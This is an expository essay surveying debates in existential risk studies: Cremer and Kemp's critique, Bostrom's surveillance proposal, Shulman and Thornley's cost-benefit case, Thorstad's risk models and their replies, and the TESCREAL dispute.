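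He qualifies this proposal heavily. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from revolt and that a world government could make a bad ideology permanent. He says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

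Cremer and Kemp doubt that such qualifications make the paper harmless. Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and presented its argument in a TED talk and on a popular podcast. An aspiring dictator could quote the conclusion and leave out the caveats. They also cite evidence that mass surveillance has done little to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States. They point out that the organisations most likely to create dangerous technologies, such as armies, large technology companies and powerful states, would often be the ones conducting the surveillance. Bostrom partly agrees, writing that better domestic surveillance might do nothing to stop states from attacking each other and might even make war more likely.

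Cremer and Kemp are less fair to Bostrom about stopping technology. They write that he calls discontinuing certain technologies "hardly realistic" and a catastrophe in its own right. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom uses these words about ending nearly all invention everywhere. He supports giving up some research, including work on biological weapons and on a cheaper way to enrich uranium with lasers. His examples don't include AI, which fits the double standard that Cremer and Kemp describe.

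The surveillance proposal also depends less on techno-utopian values than they suggest. A disaster that kills 15% of humanity is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors recover, but a permanent dictatorship is. A strict follower of maxipok should therefore be very reluctant to risk a permanent dictatorship to prevent such a disaster. Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he thought even people who distrust their governments would accept more surveillance to stop the occasional destruction of whole regions. The techno-utopian view appears elsewhere in the paper, where he claims that ending all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe.

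The economist Robin Hanson criticized the argument on different grounds in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warned against basing policy on unlikely but extreme cases, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

### Security for whom?

Cremer and Kemp connect the surveillance proposal to a longer history of emergency powers. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of its provisions became the basis for lasting surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led to a system that lets the American president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after accounting for the disaster's severity. The provisions may not have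 caused the deaths, since badly run governments might both lose more lives and rely more on emergency powers.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, explain how a danger becomes a reason for such powers through what scholars of international relations call securitisation. Someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, and so justifies measures that normal politics would not allow. Hobson and Corry were responding to Sears (2020), who wanted governments to make humanity's survival the centre of security policy in *Existential Security*.

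They see a problem with applying this idea to risks. A threat is close and specific, like an army at the border, and the emergency can end when the army leaves. A risk is a condition that might lead to harm, and there will always be more risks. A government that treats every risk to humanity as a threat could therefore keep its emergency powers indefinitely.

Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for humanity. People in power have often excluded others from "humanity" or "civilisation" while claiming to act on its behalf, and rich and poor countries do not cause or suffer global dangers equally. They fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite" that serves the interests of the states already in charge.

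Hobson and Corry are warning about how the language of survival could be used. They do not give a case in which a government has seized power by citing existential risk, and the nearest precedents come from terrorism and nuclear weapons. Governments can also endanger people by doing too little under normal politics. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that the danger of nuclear war already amounts to an emergency, which the existing international order has not dealt with. Bostrom makes a similar point about the Cold War, when both superpowers understood the danger for decades and still kept most of their weapons.

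### How unrepresentative is the framework?

Cremer and Kemp argue that the techno-utopian approach is a rare view, and that relying on it is risky for a field concerned with all of humanity. They cite a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 23.6% favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Total utilitarians are a small part of that family. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey by the World Transhumanist Association of its members. Of the 760 who replied, 90% were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33.

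The first figure describes philosophers, and the second describes members of one organisation who answered its questionnaire, so neither measures what the public believes. The first does not make consequentialism look unusual among philosophers, since only 25.9% favoured its main rival, deontology, and no theory had a majority. Many people who have never heard of transhumanism might share some of its aims, such as living to 150 in good health. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept some or all of it.

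The figures also don't describe existential risk researchers. Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that no techno-utopian approach existed, or that it did not dominate the field. Other researchers came to the subject from public health and see extinction as the largest case of an ordinary kind of risk. Cremer and Kemp rely on the field's most cited papers and best-known books. These are good evidence about the ideas outsiders encounter, but learning what researchers believe would require asking them.

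Surveys on extinction itself would be more useful. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) gave members of the public a version of Parfit's comparison between peace, near-extinction and extinction. Most did not see the step from near-extinction to extinction as the greater loss, but many more did when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences. Cremer and Kemp stress how strongly the answers depended on the wording. The results suggest that many people have no settled view about the far future, which makes it hard to say that any view represents them.

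Cremer and Kemp accept that a view can be rare and still be true. They want more representative research because nobody can be certain which moral view is right. Defenders reply that moral uncertainty might favour specialisation. Suppose longtermists put 90% of their concern into existential risk policy and 10% into health policy, while everyone else does the reverse. Each group gets half of what it wants if the two have equal say in both areas, but 90% if each controls the area it cares about most. On this view, longtermists should be overrepresented in a small field that few others care about.

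The argument for specialisation works as long as the field's decisions have little effect on everyone else. But if existential risk policy included making everyone wear a camera around their neck, other people might care 60% about that policy and 40% about health. Leaving existential risk to the longtermists would then give them only 40% of what they want, less than they would get by sharing control of both areas. Specialisation is therefore a good reason to let longtermists do the research, but a poor reason to let them decide whether to adopt its most intrusive proposals.

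Defenders can answer that researchers don't make those decisions, because governments consult many groups before passing a law. Cremer and Kemp reply that the field deliberately seeks influence. As prime minister, Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work, the UN Secretary-General used the field's ideas in a major report, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience passes researchers' advice to the British government. These examples show access rather than control, but access still matters if governments hear from only one part of the field. In a summary added to the 2024 version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp go further and charge that the approach serves the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

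### The dispute over publication

Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post about how hard it had been to publish. The public version was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp had chosen because they expected disagreement. Some reviewers improved the argument, but others, including senior researchers, tried to prevent publication, mainly for fear of offending donors such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

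Several funders replied in the discussion. William MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help fund critical work. Another grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions. A third wrote that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds said the organization, which makes grants within the movement, was interested in paying for critiques.

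Both accounts could be true, since researchers who depend on a few donors may censor themselves even if the donors would welcome criticism. The discussion has too little evidence to show how much pressure there was. Cremer did not name the people who had tried to stop the paper, and one commenter asked what exactly they had done and whether the threat to funding was real. The funders' promises covered only their own future decisions, and nobody produced a record of past grants that could have helped show whether the fear was justified.

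The same commenter thought the paper had met resistance because it covered too much and asserted more than it argued. They added that funders are responsible for limiting the reach of harmful and mistaken arguments. Others objected strongly, since donors can't easily tell a bad argument from an unwelcome one. Cremer and Kemp replied that they meant the paper to raise open questions, much like a research agenda. Parts of it do read that way, but listing unanswered questions is weak evidence that they have no good answers.

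Cremer's post called for larger changes than the paper did. She wanted effective altruists to break up their big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and make funding decisions more transparent. A commenter pointed out that most of the big funders are private foundations, so it was unclear who could break them up. The worry about depending on a few donors soon proved well founded for another reason, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and brought down a fund that had started making large grants to longtermist projects earlier that year.

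### Separating risk from ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field's work into four inquiries so that people who disagree about the future can still use one another's results. This table illustrates the division with questions about nuclear war.

| Inquiry | A question about nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | How likely is a war that kills a tenth of humanity? |
| Extinction risks | How much would such a war raise the chance that nobody survives? |
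| Extinction ethics | How bad would it be if nobody survived, and why? |
| Existential ethics | If the survivors farmed peacefully forever, would humanity have lost anything important? |

The first two need evidence about weapons, climate and food, while the last two need moral argument. Ord's one-in-six figure combines them because it covers extinction and every other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction. Separate estimates would prevent that mistake and let readers who reject Ord's values still use the part that doesn't depend on them.

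Cremer and Kemp accept that the separation can't be complete. Someone still has to decide whether the death of a tenth of humanity is the right threshold, and a government choosing between remedies has to compare different kinds of harm. Cremer and Kemp want citizens to make these choices by deliberating and then voting. Researchers would submit their policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary people, who would have to live with the results.

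They give two main reasons to expect good decisions. One is a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. But the problem-solvers in that model all agree on what counts as a better solution and differ only in how they search for it. People who disagree about the billion-year society don't agree on what they are looking for. The result therefore supports including more disciplines in risk research much better than it supports settling by vote what humanity's potential is.

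The other reason is that voters would block extreme measures. Cremer and Kemp think citizens would almost never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future. They also cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely.

This safeguard relies on voters protecting themselves, and future people have no vote. If a policy would benefit everyone alive and harm people born in 300 years, a majority might well choose it. One forum critic complained that the paper does not mention this problem. A longtermist could say that ignoring future people is undemocratic, because they will probably outnumber everyone alive today. Cremer and Kemp do have some evidence that citizens look beyond their own interests, since assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures to cut emissions. The longtermist alternative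 also has a weakness, because future people cannot correct a researcher who claims to represent them.

Kemp developed the political side of this argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse. He calls a society a "Goliath" if a few people dominate the rest through force and control of resources. He argues that inequality weakens such societies until war, drought or disease brings them down, and that ordinary people have sometimes been healthier and freer afterwards. He expects a modern collapse to be more harmful, because states now have nuclear weapons and most people depend on global supply chains for food. He traces the greatest dangers to a few powerful states and companies, and recommends citizens' assemblies and limits on wealth.

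In 2021 Cremer and Kemp mainly asked for democracy as a check on researchers. In the book, Kemp presents democracy as a way to reduce the risk itself. His historical cases can show that unequal societies have often broken down, but many of those societies were small and none had nuclear weapons or AI, so the cases are weaker evidence about how a more equal world would manage those technologies.

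## Whether preventing extinction matters without a vast technological future

A person can strongly want to prevent human extinction without caring whether humans ever settle other star systems. Cremer and Kemp accept this but argue that the non-utilitarian reasons for fearing extinction do not support strong longtermism. Since about 2017, philosophers have examined how much those reasons can justify. One has also found a problem, even for total utilitarians, with the argument from a vast future.

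### Reasons that need no vast future

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gave one of the narrowest answers in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017). As a contractualist, she considers an act wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In her view, nobody can wrong people who never exist, so neither the lost generations nor the loss of intelligent life as such makes extinction wrong. She thinks it is wrong only because it harms people who do exist. They might die early or in pain, and the last of them might find it unbearable to watch humanity end.

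On this view, contrary to Parfit, a war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99% of people mainly because it kills the last 1% too. Preventing extinction therefore deserves about as much effort as preventing any other disaster with a similar number of victims, which is still a great deal. It also implies that a painless extinction that everyone freely chose would not be wrong.

Samuel Scheffler doubts that people would take the end of humanity calmly. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal life, but that a collision will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a world, borrowed from a novel by P. D. James, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody in that world dies early, yet Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, would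 see little point in work that might produce results in fifty years.

Scheffler is guessing how people would react, and nobody can test the guess properly. If he is right, everyone alive has a personal stake in humanity's survival, including people who never have children. But that stake hardly grows with the number of future people. A cancer researcher, for example, needs successors who can use her results, and ten billion would do as well as 10²³.

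Johann Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) comes closer to explaining why the last 1% might matter so much. Frick thinks that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that people who value something in this way have reason to want it to last. Someone who loves a language that few people still speak, for example, has a strong reason to keep it from dying out, but no reason to want as many speakers as possible. Frick can therefore treat extinction as a special loss while denying that anyone has a duty to create happy people.

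In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) cites Frick and Narveson for the view that improving the lives of people who would otherwise not exist does not make the world better. This view could lead someone to deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic, but a person who accepts it can still agree with Frick that humanity is worth preserving.

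Ord's *The Precipice* gives three more reasons to prevent extinction. The first is that people alive today inherited their knowledge and institutions from thousands of earlier generations and, since they can't repay their ancestors, owe it to them to pass the inheritance on. Second, Ord compares humanity to a reckless adolescent and argues that a civilisation, like a person, can lack prudence and patience. Third, if humans are the only intelligent beings in the universe, their extinction would remove something that exists nowhere else. This last reason would be much weaker if intelligent life turned out to be common.

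The billion-year society could satisfy all these reasons if its people kept learning and making things. But the reasons don't determine how much we should give up to prevent extinction. Someone who loves a dying language will pay for dictionaries and schools, but she would not let children starve to save it. Frick and Ord can explain why preventing extinction should rank above preventing an otherwise similar disaster, but their reasons don't easily support the conclusion that it outweighs nearly everything else.

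### What present citizens should be willing to pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that saving people who are already alive would justify governments spending far more on prevention than they do now. They apply the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than the 10% of humanity that other researchers use.

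For the risks, they mostly rely on Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is about 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 83%. The rest of the calculation follows in steps:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe in a century | at least 17% |
| Chance in one decade, at a constant rate | 1.85% |
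| An American's chance of dying in one this decade | about 1% |
| Cost of a ten-year programme to reduce the risk | less than $400 billion |
| Reduction in the decade's risk | at least 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value for Americans alive in 2025 | about $517 billion |

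The $7 million is the lowest value in the range that the US Department of Transportation uses for a "statistical life". Economists estimate such values from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or from the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average.

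Most of the money would go to biosecurity, including vaccines, protective equipment, and a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and about the same for nuclear risks. They consider their assumptions cautious. The benefits are more than twenty times the cost, assuming a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate.

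The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they have no data on how often such measures work. On their other assumptions, the programme breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points. That is a thirtieth of the decade's risk if Ord's estimates are right, but a third of it if the true risk is ten times smaller. The calculation also treats Ord's 10% estimate for AI as the chance of at least five billion deaths, although his figure includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

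The spending on pandemics has better support, because the case for it doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and the world has had roughly one pandemic that bad per century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

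Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they don't want governments to base policy on it. If the loss of future generations were an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions, medical care and parks, or pay some people to live permanently in sealed underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. Ord doesn't think longtermist reasons lead so easily to excess. He thinks many moral views must regard it as especially bad for one generation to wipe out humanity, and his own definition of longtermism includes reasons based on the past.

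Longtermists would still go beyond the cost-benefit programme by funding some expensive measures against AI and pandemics that fail its test. They would also move money away from preventing nuclear war, which Ord considers much more likely to kill billions than to permanently end humanity's prospects. And they would build refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and start again. A refuge would save too few people to be worth its cost to present citizens, but those few could be enough to prevent extinction.

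Shulman and Thornley propose that governments pay for refuges to the extent citizens want them for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the country could spend $1.65 billion a year. They expect this compromise to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would, because governments would fund the cheapest and most effective measures first, leaving less risk for later measures to remove. Their expectation is plausible, but they do not estimate how quickly the returns fall.

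### What the public says about extinction

Whether citizens would pay the $5 depends on what they think they would lose. "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) gives some idea. Its experiments had 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British students. In a version of Parfit's comparison, participants ranked three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and extinction. Those who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the last two.

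Only 23% did so, according to Shulman and Thornley. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than it is now.

Other versions of the question help explain the low starting figure. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, and when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. Participants seem to have focused on the immediate deaths, much as Finneron-Burns does, and to have noticed the lost future when the catastrophe killed no people.

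The 77% doesn't necessarily show public support for the techno-utopian approach, because the question described a future with far less suffering and no wars or crime without saying that technology would bring it about. A well-governed society on Earth might fit the description just as well. But the result suggests that a hopeful picture of the future makes people care more about preventing extinction.

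The study tested more than one group, but its participants came from two rich countries, so a replication elsewhere by an independent team would provide stronger evidence. Caviola, Matthew Coleman and others later ran a related study, "How Important Is the End of Humanity?" (2023), in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but treated it as one important problem among several. The typical American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would need to be around 30% before preventing it became the top priority.

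### A model in which high risk lowers the stakes

Bostrom's arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste* gives a total utilitarian an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument and asks what follows if the danger is as great as people in the field believe. He finds that greater danger tends to make reducing the risk less valuable. Vanderbilt University announced the result in *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). It surprised many readers because people usually work harder to prevent a disaster when it is more likely.

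Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in each. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries that humanity might survive gives

value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

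At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it comes to 999.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for what follows, which adds up to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore

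*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on the size of the risk. Reducing a 20% risk by a tenth adds 0.1 centuries of value, and so does reducing a 2% risk by a tenth. Even removing this century's risk completely adds only one century of value. When the risk is larger, people can remove more of it, but the future they save will probably be shorter.

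Measuring the reduction in percentage points further weakens the pessimists' case for reducing risk. A reduction of one-tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005 centuries if the risk is 20%, and a hundred times as much if the risk is 0.2%.

By Bostrom's cautious estimate, which assumes a billion people on Earth, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 10⁸ lives on average. If a population of that size faces a 20% risk every century, the expected number of people living after this century is far smaller, and the same reduction saves about 50 lives.

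A tenth of a century is still a large benefit, equivalent to ten more years of life for each of eight billion people. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would therefore be among the best things a government could do. Thorstad disputes the claim that even a tiny reduction is worth more than any effort against poverty or disease.

Thorstad considers several ways to defend that claim. Later centuries might be better than this one because they contain more or happier people. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is ten times as valuable as the first, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 0.5 centuries. If value grows with the square of time, the figure is 4.5 centuries, or 49,950 if the risk is only 0.2%, so growth matters most to people who are already optimistic about survival. Institutions founded today might also lower the risk in every later century.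 But lowering a constant 20% risk by a tenth in every century would gain only five-ninths of a century.

### The time of perils

The claim is much easier to defend if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that civilisations enter when they discover powerful technologies and leave if they learn to limit them. The time of perils hypothesis is that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

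Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, including this one. Reducing this century's risk does most of its good if humanity also survives the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries and reaches safety. The main part of the gain is therefore

*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × value of the safe future

If the danger ends after this century and later risk is 0.01% per century, the safe future is worth 9,999 centuries. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk then adds 0.02 × 9,999, or about 200 centuries, compared with 0.1 in the simple model. This table gives the gain, in centuries of present value, for the same reduction under other assumptions:

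| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

For preventing extinction now to matter greatly, the danger has to end soon and the later risk has to be tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do everything possible to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

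This problem applies to any very long future, including one without posthumans or space settlement. Cremer and Kemp's billion-year society would have to survive ten million centuries, but at a risk of 0.1% per century it would last only a thousand centuries on average. Anyone who hopes for such a long future has to explain why the danger will end.

### Wisdom, wealth and space

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its power. Thorstad complains that they say little about what this wisdom is or why people should expect it soon. He considers unity, which is one of Ord's civilisational virtues. A country with 5% of the world's population might care only about its own citizens, while a world government would care about everyone and so have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. Thorstad thinks the resulting reduction would be much smaller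 than pessimists need.

This calculation probably underestimates what unity could do. It measures how much more a government would care, but cooperation also makes new policies possible. No single country can enforce a worldwide ban on biological weapons, however much it cares. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that such cooperation is likely within a century or two, or that it would last.

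Economists have a more precise argument. Pollution sometimes rises as a poor country industrialises and falls again once it is rich, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk might follow the same path. In his model, people work either on producing goods or on safety. With *C* for the output of consumer goods and *H* for the output of the safety sector, the risk is

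risk = constant × *C*^ε ÷ *H*^β

where ε is how strongly consumption raises the risk and β is how strongly safety work lowers it. If the two are equal, doubling both outputs leaves the risk unchanged, so society has to move workers into safety to make progress. Aschenbrenner shows that under a range of conditions a well-run society would do so. Another car or holiday adds little to an already rich life, and rich people have more to lose by dying. Risk might rise for centuries and then fall towards zero.

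Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several objections. Pessimists mostly fear new technologies, not high consumption, and the same technologies can serve both sectors. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth can be used to direct one towards it. Finally, the model assumes that society spends optimally, but pessimists themselves complain that governments neglect existential risk.

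Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) address the objection about technology more directly in a later version of the theory, *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that faster technological development can raise the risk per year but lower the risk that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. They allow for exceptions, including very bad policy and cases where the speed itself is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that stagnation is not safe if a risky technology, such as nuclear weapons, already exists.

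Space settlement would help mainly with natural hazards such as asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at one in six and the risk from all natural hazards at one in 10,000, so removing the natural risks would leave the total almost unchanged. Thorstad doubts that a hostile superintelligence able to take over the Earth would be stopped by a few settlers on Mars, or that terrorists could release a deadly virus everywhere except Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be harder to reach, but they will not exist for millennia.

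People might also escape the time of perils without new technology, by permanently giving up the most dangerous technologies, as Joy wanted. If this left only natural risks, and those stayed at Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century, humanity would last a million years on average. That corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where reducing this century's risk by a tenth can be worth 200 centuries. But people would have to dismantle existing weapons and keep the ban in force for a million years, and to reach a billion years they would also need good protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes. The argument for preventing extinction can therefore work without a high-technology future, but it still depends on safety lasting for an extraordinarily long time.

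### How longtermists reply

Thorstad calls the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, and his critics answer that they don't need to be conclusive. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. With a 10% chance of the best case in the table and a 90% chance of the simple model, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth

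0.10 × 200 + 0.90 × 0.1 ≈ 20 centuries

That is two hundred times the result from the simple model alone. A 1% chance would still give about two centuries. Bringing the result back near 0.1 would require showing that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, which is much harder than showing that it is unproven. When a commenter asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the reply's author called the 5% a subjective judgement.

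The same reply distinguishes two patterns of risk. A nuclear war can happen in any century as long as the weapons exist, so the danger accumulates. The arrival of superintelligent AI might be dangerous only once, because people who survive the transition may not face it again. *Extinction risk and longtermism* also explains why uncertainty about the risk makes a long future more likely. At the Stern Review's 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this yearly figure at least ten times too high, and a yearly risk of 0.01% gives a 37% chance of surviving that long. Someone who finds both yearly figures equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, nearly all of which comes from the lower figure.

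This is the best answer to Thorstad, as long as the chance of lasting safety is actually estimated rather than chosen to keep the future large. But part of his conclusion still holds. Longtermists can't raise the stakes by stressing how dangerous every century will be, and how much they should spend now depends heavily on whether they can say what would make humanity safe.

Other replies depend on a technological future. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that advanced technology might create enormous amounts of well-being in a short time, so the stakes could be vast even if humanity eventually goes extinct. Someone who expects only ordinary lives on Earth can't use this argument, because there is a limit to how much well-being eight billion people can experience in a century.

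Thorstad has also questioned how large future populations will be, since birth rates fall as countries become richer. In the discussion following Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility is unlikely to last forever, because families that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. He added that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. The argument about families could hold on Earth alone, although the planet can feed only so many people, but the one about digital minds relies on the technological future that the field's founders envisioned.

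Philip Trammell, who wrote the growth papers with Aschenbrenner, made a more modest defence in the same discussion. He cited Hilary Greaves and MacAskill's argument that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as one to the best global health charity does in the short term, even if the future is worth fairly little. Thorstad had already accepted that an earlier asteroid survey was a good case for longtermism, but he regards it as unusual because astronomers can calculate orbits far ahead. Critics in the discussion added that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, whose effects are harder to predict. One critic also pointed out that a high risk from AI weakens the case for monitoring asteroids, since humanity may not survive to benefit.

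### Surviving or flourishing

Thorstad's model concerns how long the future will be and takes its quality as given. The essay series *Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers whether longtermists should work on improving that quality instead. It rates the future on a scale from 0, if humanity dies out soon, to 1, if humanity achieves about the best future open to it. The expected value is then the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it survives.

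In one of MacAskill's examples, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but would achieve only 10% of what it could if it survived. The future has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. On these numbers, the failure to flourish is a problem 36 times as large as the danger of extinction.

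MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future could look wonderful to its inhabitants and still fall far short of the best possible one. They might mistreat animals or digital minds without realising it, as past societies accepted slavery, or waste most of the resources in space. The series therefore recommends work on questions like who controls advanced AI, how countries divide space, and what rights digital minds should have.

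The figure of 36 measures how much there is to gain, but not how easy it would be to gain it. People know some ways to make a pandemic less likely, and almost everyone agrees that they should. They know much less about how to improve civilisation thousands of years from now, and they disagree about what would count as an improvement. An attempt to set the values of the far future could also go badly wrong if the people in charge have the wrong values.

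The ranking also depends on what the best future is. If the best future uses the resources of many galaxies, the billion-year society scores close to zero, and working on quality looks far more important than working on survival. But suppose someone thinks a billion good years on Earth is already 90% as good as a future could be. With an 80% chance of survival, making survival certain would add 0.18 and perfecting the future would add only 0.08, so this person should work on preventing extinction first.

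## The dispute over eugenics, colonial history and the TESCREAL label

Rating a future from 0 to 1, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, requires deciding what the best future would be. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that many people in existential risk studies and the AI industry inherited their idea of the best future from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Torres, who also co-wrote *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, was a longtermist before coming to see longtermism as dangerous.

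According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the paper began with the question of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in AI. AGI usually means a machine that could do almost any intellectual task, but its builders define it in different ways. Gebru and Torres think engineers can't test a system for safety if nobody has said what it is for, so they looked into why people want to build AGI anyway.

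### Seven overlapping movements

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements that Gebru and Torres treat as one ideological family:

| Movement | Central idea | Where it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should be free to use technology to go far beyond present biological limits | World Transhumanist Association, 1998 |
| Extropianism | Technology and free markets can expand intelligence, order and lifespans without limit | *Extropy* magazine, 1988 |
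| Singularitarianism | Self-improving machines will soon transform the world | Singularity Institute, 2000 |
| Cosmism | Humans should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should find and fund the ways of doing the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
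| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Oxford, 2010s |

There is good evidence that the same people were involved in several of these movements. Bostrom posted on the Extropians' email list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and wrote papers that longtermists built on. Yudkowsky was on the same list before he founded the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. Goertzel, another former Extropian, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence".

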